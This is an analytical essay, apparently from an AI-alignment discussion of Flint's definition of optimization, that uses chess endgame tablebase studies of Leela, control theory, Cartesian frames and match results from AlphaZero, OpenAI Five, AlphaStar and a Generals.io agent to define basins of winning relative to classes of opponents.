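Researchers can test whether a trained agent plays perfectly only where perfect play is known. According to a University of Alberta (2024) presentation on evaluating engines, this rules out openings and middle games in chess, Go and shogi, but leaves chess endgames and certain Go puzzles that mathematicians can solve exactly. Several researchers at the university have therefore used endgames to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built to reproduce AlphaZero.

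Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, gave Leela every legal position in nine kinds of endgame with three or four pieces, counting mirror images once and leaving out positions where the choice of move makes no difference. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow winning move was not a mistake. Researchers have measured people in much the same way, and *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) describes error rates in simple endgames as high for amateurs and noticeable even for the best players.

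Haque and colleagues tested two networks. The weak one had received just 60 updates after starting from random play, and the strong one was the best of its series at the time. Each network played once without search, simply choosing the move to which it gave the highest probability, and once with a search of 400 simulations per move, half the number that AlphaZero used in training. Adding up the six four-piece endgames, which contain 20.6 million positions, gives these totals:

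| Version of Leela | Mistakes | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network, no search | 2,061,880 | 10.0% |
| Weak network, 400 simulations | 171,936 | 0.83% |
| Strong network, no search | 47,581 | 0.23% |
| Strong network, 400 simulations | 714 | 0.0035% |

In the three-piece endgames, the strong network with search made no mistakes. Of the 714 remaining mistakes with four pieces, 423 came from king and pawn against king and pawn, and none came from king and rook against king and rook.

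More search removed most of the remaining errors. In won positions with a pawn on each side, the strong network without search threw away about one win in 230. With 400 simulations it threw away one in 10,000, and with 1,600 one in 70,000. Chess programs typically examine millions of positions before a move in a serious game, so Leela's error rate in such endgames is probably even lower in serious games.

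*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares Leela with Stockfish, an open-source engine that combines a conventional search with a small neural network. The study used versions of the two engines with similar playing strength and tested them on 17 endgames of three, four or five pieces, with a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. Without search, Leela missed 1.32% of the wins and Stockfish missed 1.47%. Both did worst in the endgame of king, bishop and knight against king and pawn, where Leela missed 3.4% of the wins and Stockfish 4.3%. When both engines searched 400 positions per move in four of the endgames, they made far fewer mistakes.

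In endgames with a queen on each side, Leela without search made a mistake in about 0.15% of positions in the 2022 study and 0.96% in the 2023 study. The later study, by Sadmine and colleagues, matched Leela's strength to a limit that Stockfish imposed and kept positions in which every move was equally good. The earlier study left those positions out, which should have raised its error rate, so the version of the network probably explains most of the difference. An error rate therefore applies to one network with one amount of search, not to Leela in general.

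### The wins that engines miss

Haque and colleagues examined how mistakes varied with a won position's distance from checkmate. For a drawn position, they used the distance after the losing move that would hold out longest. With 400 simulations, the strong network made mistakes only when the distance was long. Without search, it did worst at distances that few positions share, possibly because such positions also seldom came up in its training games.

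Some errors come from the network's estimate of the result. In one endgame, two king moves won and a third only drew, but the network valued the drawing move at 0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1, higher than either winning move. The search evaluates positions with the same network, so it started with the same error and needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move. In another position, the network without search picked the right pawn move, but a search of up to 1,600 simulations replaced it with a king move that only drew. Search eventually corrected every such mistake that the researchers followed up.

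Sadmine and colleagues examined endgames in which Black, the losing side, had only a king and a pawn. White usually wins these easily by capturing the pawn, and Leela made fewer mistakes when White was already attacking it. With king and rook against king and pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 29% of the positions Leela played correctly but only 3% of those it got wrong. Stockfish showed the opposite pattern with king, queen and rook against king and pawn. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions Stockfish got wrong and 58% of those it played correctly, which the researchers call a cause for concern.

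Forced wins that begin with a sacrifice are hard for a network because the position looks worse until the end. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) analyzes a chess position in which a player can force checkmate by giving up the queen. The network it studies gave that player a 12.3% chance of winning before the sacrifice and a 100% chance after the queen made its capture. Every other move left the player almost certain to lose.

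Search can miss a sacrifice too. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela on a famous puzzle with a long forced checkmate. Leela had not found it after examining 60 million positions. It spent 92.5% of its search on one capture and 7.4% on the correct knight check, partly because its network had given the capture about twice the probability of the check. Leela had to find the entire checkmate before it would rate the sacrifices leading to it as worthwhile.

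*Impartial Games* (2022) describes a weakness that has more in common with the stone game. Leela often misjudges positions that depend on zugzwang, where a player loses only because he has to move. Whose turn it is decides the result, as it does with a pile of four stones. The paper reproduces this with a chess position built to mimic a version of Nim, a game in which players take objects from several heaps. It also examines a game against Stockfish in which Leela overlooked a forced checkmate in five moves. It argues that a conventional search would have found the checkmate almost instantly, because it examines all the short lines instead of concentrating on those a network rates highly.

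These positions show that a strong agent can miss a forced win, but not how often it does, because researchers picked them for their difficulty. The tablebase studies measure this rate, but only for positions with a few pieces.

### From correct moves to forced wins

A player's chance of failing to win from a won position can be much higher than its error rate per position. Suppose a player spoils a won position with probability 1.32% on each move, the rate for Leela without search. If the mistakes were independent, the player would fail about a third of the time when a win needed 30 correct moves. Real mistakes are not independent because they cluster in hard positions, and the opponent's moves partly determine which positions come up.

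A player can stay in a won position on every move and still never win. Moving between won positions keeps the token inside the attractor, but A makes progress only if the rank falls. This makes no difference in the stone game, where every move shrinks the pile. In chess, a player can move a rook back and forth in a won endgame until the fifty-move rule allows the opponent to claim a draw. Haque and colleagues didn't count moves that delayed the win as mistakes, and they left open how often Leela would run into the rule.

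Changing step 2 of the procedure gives the positions from which a particular agent wins against all legal play. The modified step adds one of A's positions only if the move the agent actually plays there leads into the set, whereas the original step adds it if some move does. The result is the agent's own basin against every opponent, which always lies within the attractor.

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) examines networks whose designers set the weights directly instead of training them on games. One network plays the endgame of king and rook against king, which the side with the rook can win from all 175,168 positions tested. The network won from 61.79% of them against an opponent who defended perfectly, but could force checkmate against every possible defense from only 8.66%. A second version, whose weights encoded the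 exact distance to checkmate, won from every position in at most 16 moves.

The difference between 61.79% and 8.66% arises because the perfect defender is just one opponent. Perfect defense means delaying checkmate as long as possible against an attacker who makes no mistakes. This network makes mistakes, so a defender can do better with moves that would lose faster to a perfect attacker but lead to positions the network handles badly. In more than half of the positions, the network beat the perfect defender but some other defense would have prevented the win.

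## How should a definition of convergence treat disturbances that an opponent chooses?

Flint's definition requires a system to keep tending towards its target set despite perturbations. It does not specify how strong or frequent the perturbations can be, or whether someone chooses them to do harm. These omissions hardly matter for the building site or the square-root program, but they matter a great deal for game-playing agents. The network that played rook endgames, for example, won from most positions against one defender, but could win against every defence from very few.

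### One push and repeated pushes

The reviewer called the words "despite perturbations" redundant because a perturbation matters only if it moves the system out of its basin. Flint partly agrees, writing that a system dies when it passes the rim of its basin. But if the words add nothing, the definition is rather weak, because many uninteresting systems have attractors. The wiki page *Defining optimization* lists such systems as a difficult case called "boring optimization".

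This argument takes for granted that nobody touches the system again after the push. To see what happens otherwise, take a system whose state is a single number *x*, and suppose that

rate of change of *x* = −*x* + *x*³ + *d*

where *d* is a disturbance from outside. With *d* = 0, the state moves towards 0 from anywhere between −1 and 1, because −*x* outweighs *x*³ there. Beyond 1 or −1 the cube is larger, and the state runs off towards infinity. The target is therefore 0 and the basin is |*x*| < 1.

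A state pushed from 0 to 0.6 and then left alone falls back to 0.1 in two time units. A second push of 0.6 at that moment takes it to 0.7, and it returns again. But if the second push comes within 0.54 time units of the first, the state is still above 0.4, and the push carries it past 1. The reviewer's argument describes each push correctly, but whether the system stays in its basin depends on when the second push comes, which an opponent can choose.

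A persistent disturbance does a different kind of damage. Suppose an adversary can set *d* to any value from −0.3 to 0.3 at any time. When *x* is positive, the most harmful choice is 0.3. The rate of change is then zero at about *x* = 0.34 and *x* = 0.79, and negative in between. A state that starts between these values falls towards 0.34 and gets no closer to 0 while the adversary holds *d* at 0.3. A state that starts above 0.79 escapes. Negative states behave the same way with the signs reversed. Against this adversary, the system reliably reaches only the wider target |*x*| ≤ 0.34, and only from |*x*| < 0.79. The redundancy argument does not cover a state held at 0.34, which is well inside the original basin but never reaches 0.

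A stronger adversary widens the target and shrinks the basin further:

| Largest disturbance | The state ends up within | It does so if it starts within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| More than 0.385 | – | No starting state |

For positive *x*, the system pulls the state towards 0 with strength *x* − *x*³, which never exceeds 0.385. An adversary who can push harder than that can expel the state wherever it starts.

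However, a disturbance's strength alone does not determine whether it drives the state out for good. A constant push of 0.4 moves the state from 0 past 1 in about 17 time units, and the state never comes back. If the push has the same strength but flips its sign every 0.1 time units, it moves the state at most 0.04 from 0. If a coin toss decides the sign every 0.1 time units, the state typically wanders about 0.09 from 0, and only an extraordinary run of tosses in one direction would drive it out.

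A commenter on Flint's essay recalled that the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes several kinds of perturbation, such as random and adversarial, and counts a system as more of an agent the more kinds it can withstand. The attribution is uncertain, because the commenter could not remember the source and guessed *The Intentional Stance*. The distinction is still sound, since at a strength of 0.4 the system above withstands a regular alternation and, for practical purposes, a coin toss, but fails against an adversary who keeps pushing the same way.

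### How control engineers state the claim

Control engineers have a standard way to include the disturbance in a claim about convergence. They call a system input-to-state stable if its distance from the target always satisfies

|*x*(*t*)| ≤ β(|*x*(0)|, *t*) + γ(largest |*d*| so far)

The term β depends on the starting state and decays to zero over time. The term γ grows with the strongest disturbance and is zero when there is none. The inequality must hold for every disturbance, so it covers those an opponent chooses as well as those that arise naturally. The system above satisfies it only locally, for disturbances weaker than 0.385 and starting states not too far from the target.

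With no disturbance, the inequality just describes convergence to an attractor. The term γ limits how far from the target a disturbance of a given strength can keep the system, and Flint's phrase "despite perturbations" gives no such limit. The reviewer is still partly right, because any smoothly changing system that settles stably at a point will also withstand a persistent disturbance if the disturbance is weak enough.

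Robustness to an opponent's moves is not automatic in chess, which has no arbitrarily weak disturbances. A single pawn move can turn a won position into a drawn one. To show that a program converges on winning from some position, one has to check the opponent's replies and cannot assume that small moves have small effects.

So far, only the fixed pull towards 0 has opposed the adversary. Suppose a controller can also push on the state, with a strength *u* of up to 0.2 in either direction, and always pushes towards 0. An adversary with a strength of 0.4 then has a net push of 0.2, so the table's row for 0.2 applies. The controller can bring the system back to within 0.21 of 0 from any state within 0.88 of 0, whereas no state was safe without it. As with Kasparov and Mr. G, the size of the basin depends on the gap in strength between the two sides.

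Contests like this are differential games, a subject that the mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Let *V*(*x*, *t*) measure how far outside the target the state will be at a fixed final time if both sides play perfectly from state *x* at time *t*, with negative values for states inside the target. *V* satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

∂*V*/∂*t* + min over *u* of max over *d* of [∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)] = 0

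Here *f* is the rate of change of the state and ∇*V* is the slope of *V*. The controller picks the *u* that is best for lowering *V*, and the adversary responds with the *d* that does most to raise it. From any state where *V* is zero or less, the controller can ensure that the system is in the target at the final time, whatever the adversary does. Engineers use this method, called reachability analysis, to find, for example, the positions from which one aircraft can keep clear of another however the other flies.

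The procedure for finding forced wins does the same for a turn-based game. "Some move" for player A corresponds to the minimum over *u*, and "every move" for the opponent corresponds to the maximum over *d*. Replacing the minimum with the push a particular controller actually makes gives that controller's own basin, which may be smaller.

### Inside the system, outside it, or in a set

A definition can place the opponent in any of three places, and the choice changes what "despite perturbations" means.

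Under Flint's rule of studying the whole system, the opponent is part of the closed system, so his moves are no longer perturbations. A perturbation is instead something like taking a pawn off the board or replacing Mr. G with another player halfway through the game. Convergence then becomes a fact about a pair of players, which anyone can test by having them play, but the result covers only that pair.

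One of the first commenters on Flint's essay proposed that a program solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that task. By this test, a video game is an optimizer, because a video game plus a human player tends towards the player winning. To fix this, the commenter suggested requiring that the system still converge however the human behaves. In a two-player game, this means requiring a win against all legal play, which is probably impossible from the starting position of chess.

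Alternatively, one can treat A and the board as the system and the opponent's moves as outside perturbations. This is closer to how people talk about a player overcoming resistance, but it makes the undisturbed system strange. An opponent who never moves runs out of time, so A wins from nearly every position without any skill. The undisturbed basin therefore contains almost every position, and only A's behavior under perturbation is informative.

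Treating the opponent as outside the system also allows an overly generous reading of "tends towards". The colleague at Johns Hopkins who discussed the satellite made a similar argument about the billiard table. Without friction, she argued, the balls would keep moving until each had fallen into a pocket. Friction stops most of them first, but if friction counts as a perturbation, the table is an optimizing system that never reaches its target. She noted that Flint's wording requires only a tendency. On that reading, a club player who has lost every game to Kasparov still tends towards winning, because Kasparov's play counts as a perturbation.

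Another commenter thought that Flint had to either require the system to reach a target configuration or supply some measure of whether it was getting closer. The choice is fairly easy for games, because every game ends and the definition can require A to have won at the end.

The third option is to consider a whole set of environments at once, with the opponent as one part of each. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, represents an agent and its environment by a table. Each row is something that the agent can do, each column is something that the environment can do, and the cell where they cross is the world that results. A set of worlds *S* is ensurable if the agent has a row that lies entirely in *S*:

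there is an *a* such that, for all *e*, *a* · *e* is in *S*

In his example the weather is either rain or sun, and the agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't. An agent that has to decide without knowing the weather can ensure that it has an umbrella, or that it has none, but not that it has one exactly when it rains. An agent that knows the weather can ensure this too, because the table then has two more rows, one for carrying the umbrella only in rain and one for carrying it only in sun.

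In a later paper, also called *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) note that the columns can include other agents and their acts. For chess, a row is a complete strategy for A, with a reply to everything the opponent might do, and a column is a complete strategy for the opponent. A's wins are ensurable from a position exactly when the position is in A's forced-win set. Swapping rows and columns gives the opponent's view of the same game, and Garrabrant points out this symmetry between agent and environment in his framework.

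By Zermelo's theorem, if one player cannot ensure a win in chess, the opponent can ensure at least a draw. Other games need not have this property. An agent without a weather forecast cannot ensure that it carries an umbrella exactly when it rains, but the weather cannot ensure a mismatch either.

Ensurable sets describe what an agent could do, since Garrabrant and colleagues start from the assumption that the agent can freely choose among its acts. A trained program has already settled on one policy, which makes it a single row. The difference shows in another of their examples, in which a driver picks a route and the numbers give how much she likes the result:

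| Route | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The driver can ensure 7 if only sun is possible and 5 if it might also be cloudy. If it might rain as well, she can still ensure 5 by taking the highway. A driver who always takes the seaside road is guaranteed 7, 5 and 1 in the same three cases. When the paper adds a country road worth 6 in all weather, a driver who can choose any road is guaranteed 6 whatever the weather, while the seaside driver is still guaranteed only 1.

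Adding possible environments to the list can lower these guarantees but never raise them. Under Garrabrant's formal comparison of agents across tables, an agent is at least as strong after its environment loses some columns. The example also shows a drawback of a worst-case standard. The highway ranks above the seaside road even if it rains only one day in a thousand, because the rainy column counts as much as any other.

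In a comment thread with Flint, a reader suggested relaxing the standard by combining the two frameworks. An optimizing agent would be one that chooses a strategy *a* such that *a* · *b* lies in the target set for every *b* in some large subset *B* of the possible environments. The reader wasn't sure how well this matched Flint's definition, because *B* would have to represent both the basin and the perturbations, whereas Flint's basin covers the agent as well as its environment, and his perturbations can affect the agent too. Flint liked the idea and offered to help turn it into a post.

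For games, the suggestion solves two problems. It requires that the agent actually choose the strategy, which distinguishes a trained program from a perfect player, and it allows a subset of environments, so it can describe a program that beats most opponents but not all. However, requiring the subset to be "large" is a weak condition. An opponent who wins every game may be one strategy among billions, so even an enormous subset can exclude it.

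An agent also does better when it knows which environment it is in, as the umbrella example shows. Garrabrant builds the table with the forecast from two smaller tables, one where it always rains and one where it is always sunny, by letting the agent pick a row for each. A player who could recognize an opponent's style after a few moves would gain in the same way, because one strategy could contain a different plan for each type of opponent. The reviewer's other complaint, that Flint's definition leaves out learning, is relevant here because an agent that doesn't know which world it is in has to find out during the game or pick a row that works in all of them.

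### Basins relative to a class of opponents

These ideas fit together into a definition that suits games. Let π be A's policy, let *O* be a set of opponents' policies, and let *p* be a probability greater than zero. The opponent-relative basin is

*B*(π, *O*, *p*) = the positions from which π wins with probability at least *p* against every σ in *O*

The name is shorthand for a combination of Flint's basin, Garrabrant's quantifiers and the reader's subset, not an established term. The set *O* is the opponent class, which can contain a single player, all professionals, every program with a given amount of search, or all legal play.

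If *O* contains one opponent, the result is Flint's basin for the closed loop of A and that opponent. If chance is involved, the result is the set of positions from which the loop reaches the target with probability at least *p*.

If *O* contains all legal play and the game has no hidden information or chance, the basin lies inside A's forced-win set, even for a very small *p*. From any position outside that set, the opponent has a strategy that never loses, so A's chance of winning against it is zero. The basin can be much smaller than the forced-win set, as it was for the rook-endgame network.

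Adding opponents to *O* can never enlarge the basin, because each one adds a condition that a position must meet. Raising *p* cannot enlarge it either. Removing opponents from *O* therefore weakens the claim that a program "wins from here", and the claim has no definite meaning unless *O* is specified.

The game with 21 stones is small enough to calculate all of this by hand. Suppose that A leaves a multiple of four whenever it can, except that with 13 stones it takes two instead of one and leaves 11. When the pile is already a multiple of four, A takes one stone.

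A starts with 21 stones and leaves 20. Whatever the opponent does, A then leaves 16. If the opponent takes one or two stones, A leaves 12 and wins against any play. If the opponent takes three, A faces 13 and makes the mistake, leaving 11. The opponent can then take three to leave 8, but to win must also take three from 7 and three from 3.

An opponent who picks each move at random takes the right number at each of these four moments with probability 1/3, so A loses one game in 81. An opponent who knows about A's mistake takes three stones from 16, plays correctly afterwards and wins every game.

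Between these two are opponents who know the rule about multiples of four but have never heard of A's mistake. They play correctly whenever they can force a win, so the only difference between them is what they do in lost positions:

| Opponent | Games A loses from 21 stones | Piles from 1 to 21 where A wins at least 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 1 in 81 | 19 |
| Knows the rule, takes one stone when lost | None | 15 |
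| Knows the rule, moves at random when lost | 1 in 3 | 11 |
| Knows the rule, takes three stones when lost | All | 11 |
| Knows A's mistake | All | 11 |

A perfect player in A's place could force a win from 16 of the 21 piles. A's basin against the random mover is larger than that set and includes 12, 16 and 20 stones, where a competent opponent would beat A. Against all legal play, A wins from only 11 piles. A's mistake at 13 removes 13 and also 17, 18, 19 and 21, because an opponent can steer the game from those piles to 13, even though A plays correctly until then.

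The last three rows have the same basin at the 95% level but different results from 21 stones. The player who always takes three stones in lost positions beats A in every game without knowing anything about A. The same policy would defeat A if an opponent had chosen it using knowledge of A. A player who takes one stone in lost positions is equally competent by the usual standard but never wins from 20 stones. A would win every game in a tournament against several such experts.

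Random play is also a poor way to look for the mistake. A tester who played 50 games of random moves against A would have a better than even chance of seeing no losses. Requiring A to win with certainty against random moves would be as demanding as requiring it to win against all legal play, because random moves eventually produce every legal sequence. With any lower required win probability, A could pass despite rare losses.

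### The rules limit what the opponent can do

The last version of Garrabrant's umbrella example gives the environment a third option, in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born. The agent has the same four rows as before, but every row now contains the meteor world. Garrabrant also calls a set preventable if the agent has a row entirely outside it, and controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable. With the forecast and without the meteor option, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, but adding the meteor option leaves it controlling nothing, because every ensurable set then contains the meteor world and no preventable set does.

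If the class of opponents includes one with unlimited power, who can take back A's winning move or unplug the computer before A makes it, then no unfinished position leads to a win against all of them. The rules prevent this by limiting each player to one legal move at a time, just as the limit on *d* kept the adversary from pushing the state out.

A small change to the limit can matter as much in a game as it did in the equation. Suppose the opponent in the stone game may take up to four stones per turn, while A may still take only up to three. The set of piles from which A can force a win shrinks from 16 of the 21 to three, those with one, two or three stones, which A can take all at once. From any larger pile, the opponent can always either take the last stones or leave A at least four, too many to take in one turn.

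Outside games, it is often unclear what the limit on disturbances should be. One commenter on Flint's essay noted that a tiny perturbation, such as flicking a power switch, can turn a strongly optimizing system into one that does nothing. The commenter concluded that nobody can measure the size of perturbations in an interesting way without already knowing which part of the system does the optimizing, and preferred to define optimization by the system's computation. In chess, disturbances can be measured without this knowledge by counting the opponent's moves. A quiet king step and a queen sacrifice each count as one move, and the rules don't include switching off the machine as a move.

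The rules also determine which parts of the system the opponent can change. Another commenter considered defining an optimizer as the part that makes a system robust to changes in the thing it acts on but fragile to changes in the optimizer itself, then dropped the definition because a well-built AI should also survive a broken server. A chess opponent can change the board but not the program that reads it. A thermostat has no such protection, and a further commenter observed that one can make a heating system aim for a higher temperature by tampering with its sensor so that it reports the room as colder than it is.

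The rules of chess do not limit what an opponent knows about the agent. The player who steers A to 13 stones makes only legal moves, and so does a chess player who has spent a year studying a program's published games. Opponents with the same legal moves can therefore belong to different classes, depending on whether they have seen the agent play, can practice against it, or have a copy of its network. An adaptive opponent is one whose play depends on such knowledge, whether gained by studying the agent beforehand, training against it, or watching it during the game.

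## How widely do trained agents win against varied opponents?

Most of the famous results for game-playing agents come from games against opponents who had little chance to study them, such as a rival program, a visiting champion team or whoever logged on to a public server. Each result is evidence about an opponent-relative basin if we know who the opponents were, where the games started and how often the agent won.

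### AlphaZero and Stockfish

DeepMind tested AlphaZero's chess against Stockfish, winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). In a first match in 2017, Silver and colleagues gave each program one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games, 25 of them as White, and drew the other 72. Computer-chess enthusiasts objected that Stockfish had too little memory and an unusual number of processor cores, and that it could not spend longer on hard moves (McGourty, 2018, *AlphaZero really is that good*).

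*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a longer match that addressed most of these objections. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 cores, as it had in the championship. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

Whether the starting position lies in AlphaZero's basin depends on the target. Against Stockfish, AlphaZero won or drew 99.4% of games but won only 15.5%. If only wins count, the starting position is outside the basin for any required probability much above 15.5%. The low win rate is less of a failure than it seems, because if chess is a draw with perfect play, AlphaZero could win only when Stockfish made a losing mistake. Stockfish must then have made one in at least one game in seven.

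DeepMind also varied the starting position. In 2017 the programs played 100 games from each of the 12 openings most popular among human players. AlphaZero came out ahead from every opening over its games as White and Black combined, but not always with each color. The chess news site ChessBase noted that as Black in the Queen's Gambit it won one game, lost two and drew 47. In the 2018 evaluation, AlphaZero again came out ahead from every common human opening.

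It also included a match starting from the openings used in the 2016 championship. AlphaZero won this match too, but both programs lost more games than usual, and both rated many of the openings as favoring one side. McGourty describes AlphaZero's play as Black from these openings as a weak spot. Some of its losses as Black may have been unavoidable, if the opening position was already in White's forced-win set.

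Thinking time also matters, because an agent that searches less follows a different policy. AlphaZero still won its match against Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's time, or about 18 minutes per game, while examining roughly one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. With a thirtieth of the time, or about six minutes, it lost.

A 1,000-game match shows less if the games repeat, and two programs that always pick the same move in the same position would play the same game over and over. When AlphaZero faced a version of Stockfish with a fixed book of opening moves, DeepMind avoided duplicate games by making AlphaZero choose its opening moves slightly at random, which led to some extra losses.

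AlphaZero's win rates in its other two games differed widely, depending on the game and the opponent. In shogi it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go it won 61% and lost 39% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program. None of these opponents learned from one game to the next. The published matches did not include Stockfish 10, which had just come out when the 2018 results appeared.

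### Public matches in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. Berner and colleagues did not think a match like this could show how the agent would cope with the variety of strategies people might try, so they let the public play against it from 18 to 21 April. In this event, called OpenAI Five Arena, it won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

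The 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes right after the two sides had chosen their heroes. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because OpenAI Five never abandons a game. The human teams would probably have lost most of them, though a few teams will have left for technical or personal reasons. Excluding the abandoned games lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0% (4,075 wins and 42 losses).

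The restrictions on the game matter more. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the researchers removed items that let one player control several units at once. In Dota 2 the choice of heroes is a large part of the starting position. If all ten heroes in a match are different, 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million pairs of teams, while 117 allow about 22 quadrillion. The Arena results cover only the smaller set, so they don't show how OpenAI Five would have played with or against the other 100 heroes.

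Berner and colleagues also describe how the basin changed during training. Early versions of the agent preferred large group fights to gathering resources. If the fights went well, they won quickly, often in under 20 minutes, but they had no way to recover if they fell behind. Later versions avoided fights and gathered resources when they were losing. The final agent could come back from positions that earlier versions would have lost, which is the kind of recovery that Flint's definition requires.

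An agent with a strong record against the public can still lose nearly every game to another opponent. After OpenAI Five's matches, the researchers trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. By the end, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the version of OpenAI Five that had beaten the world champions.

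DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which each player commands one of three races with different units. DeepMind trained it in a league of agents that kept adapting to one another. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) reports that it reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. According to DeepMind (2019), it earned this rank on Battle.net, the official game server, on the same maps and under the same conditions as human players.

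OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games, while AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, so the two percentages measure different things. A player can outrank 99.8% of the others and still lose many games, because a ladder (a public ranking in which players earn ratings from their games) normally pairs people of similar strength. The top 0.2% of ranked players, or one in 500, may also have been better than AlphaStar.

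### Two months on the Generals.io ladder

These three agents are now seven or more years old. A more recent agent plays Generals.io, a browser game in which two players spread armies over a grid. Each player sees only their own cells and the adjacent ones, and wins by capturing the other's base, called the general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trained the agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against its current self and received a reward only for winning.

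From 8 April to 8 June 2026 the researchers ran one unchanging version of the agent on the game's public ladder, using two accounts. In that time 14,616 players completed 173,776 ranked games. The agent took part in 1,147 of these and won 946, or 82.5%. One of its accounts was first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with the test, by between 2.7 and 20.4 stars, the unit in which the site displays ratings. The next table gives its results against human players:

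| Opponent's rating in stars | Games | Agent won | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 158 | 110 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 263 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 198 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 306 | 88.4% |

The agent won most of its games against every group and against each of the 24 opponents it met at least ten times in the two months. The most successful of these opponents beat it in 9 of 21 games. Up to 20 September, the agent won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu, the other of the two highest-rated humans.

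Even so, no group of opponents lost 95% of its games, and players rated below 80 still won one game in nine. Luck probably explains some of the agent's losses. The game places the two generals at random on a random map and hides most of it, so a weaker player may find the agent's general first. These results suggest that ordinary starting positions on the ladder belong to a basin that requires a win probability of at least 0.5, but that most fall outside one that requires 0.95. The table also averages over maps, so we can't tell from it whether the agent usually loses on particular maps.

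### What an average win rate measures

Suppose that an agent wins with probability *p*ᵢ against opponent *i*, and that this opponent accounts for a share *w*ᵢ of its games. Its average win rate is then

*W* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

An opponent-relative basin depends on the smallest of the *p*ᵢ, whereas the average win rate depends just as much on each opponent's share of the games. Without playing any differently, the Generals.io agent would have averaged 69.6% against human players if the site had matched it only with the strongest group, and 88.4% if only with the weakest. The actual shares were uneven, and two opponents, Mithraaaa and Kongbai, accounted for 379 of its 1,147 games, about a third. It met 173 accounts, a little over 1% of the number of active players.

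Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, make a related point about computer searches for good strategies in games such as Pong. They warn that a strategy's best score may just mean that it met the worst opponent, so they compare sets of strategies in a tournament where all of them face the same opponents. This comparison is fair, but the result still depends on who is in the tournament.

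A high average win rate limits how many of an agent's games can have been against opponents who beat it at least half the time. If such opponents account for a share *w* of its games, the agent should lose at least *w*/2 of all its games to them. OpenAI Five lost 0.6% of its Arena games, so these opponents can have played at most about 1.2% of them. The Generals.io agent lost 17.5% of its games, so the limit is 35%, but the real share was probably far smaller, judging by its records against regular opponents.

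This limit applies only to the opponents who actually played, as often as they played. A rare way to beat an agent hardly affects its average until opponents start to look for it. If one team had found a way to beat OpenAI Five every time and had used it in five Arena games, the average would have fallen by less than 0.07 percentage points. If every other team had then copied the method, the average in later games could have dropped to zero without any change to the agent.

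### What Elo ratings predict

Ratings partly solve the problem of unequal opponents, because they give more credit for beating a strong player than a weak one. The Elo system, which Straka and colleagues used to check the ladder's own ratings, consists of two lines:

*e* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

*R*_A′ = *R*_A + *K*(*y* − *e*)

The first line computes player A's expected score *e* from the ratings of A and B, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. The second line adjusts A's rating after the game according to the actual score *y*. *K* sets how much one game can change the rating. With *K* = 10, beating an equal opponent adds 5 points. The rating reflects roughly the last 40 games when *K* = 10 and about the last ten when *K* = 40.

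Elo also predicts results between players who have never met, because the formula implies that odds multiply. If A beats B three times out of four and B beats C three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so A should beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

Bots on the Generals.io ladder allow a small check of this. An older learning agent, zero v3, won 54.8% of its 529 games against Human.exe, a program that follows hand-written rules. The new agent beat zero v3 in 22 of 23 games, and its one loss was due to a failed connection. Multiplying the odds from these two matchups gives the new agent a predicted win rate of about 96% against Human.exe, and it won all 13 of their rated games. This fits the prediction, but 13 games are a weak test, since an agent with a true win rate of 80% would also win 13 in a row about one time in 18.

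Straka and colleagues recalculated every player's Elo rating from all 173,776 games. With *K* = 10, the agent finished 154 points ahead of the next best player, which predicts that it would win 71% of their games. It actually won 74% and 64% of its games against the two strongest humans. It also came first with *K* = 20 and *K* = 40, but less securely. When the researchers resampled whole days of games to see how much the ranking depended on chance, another player rated at least as high in 0.3% of the samples with *K* = 10 and in 25% with *K* = 40.

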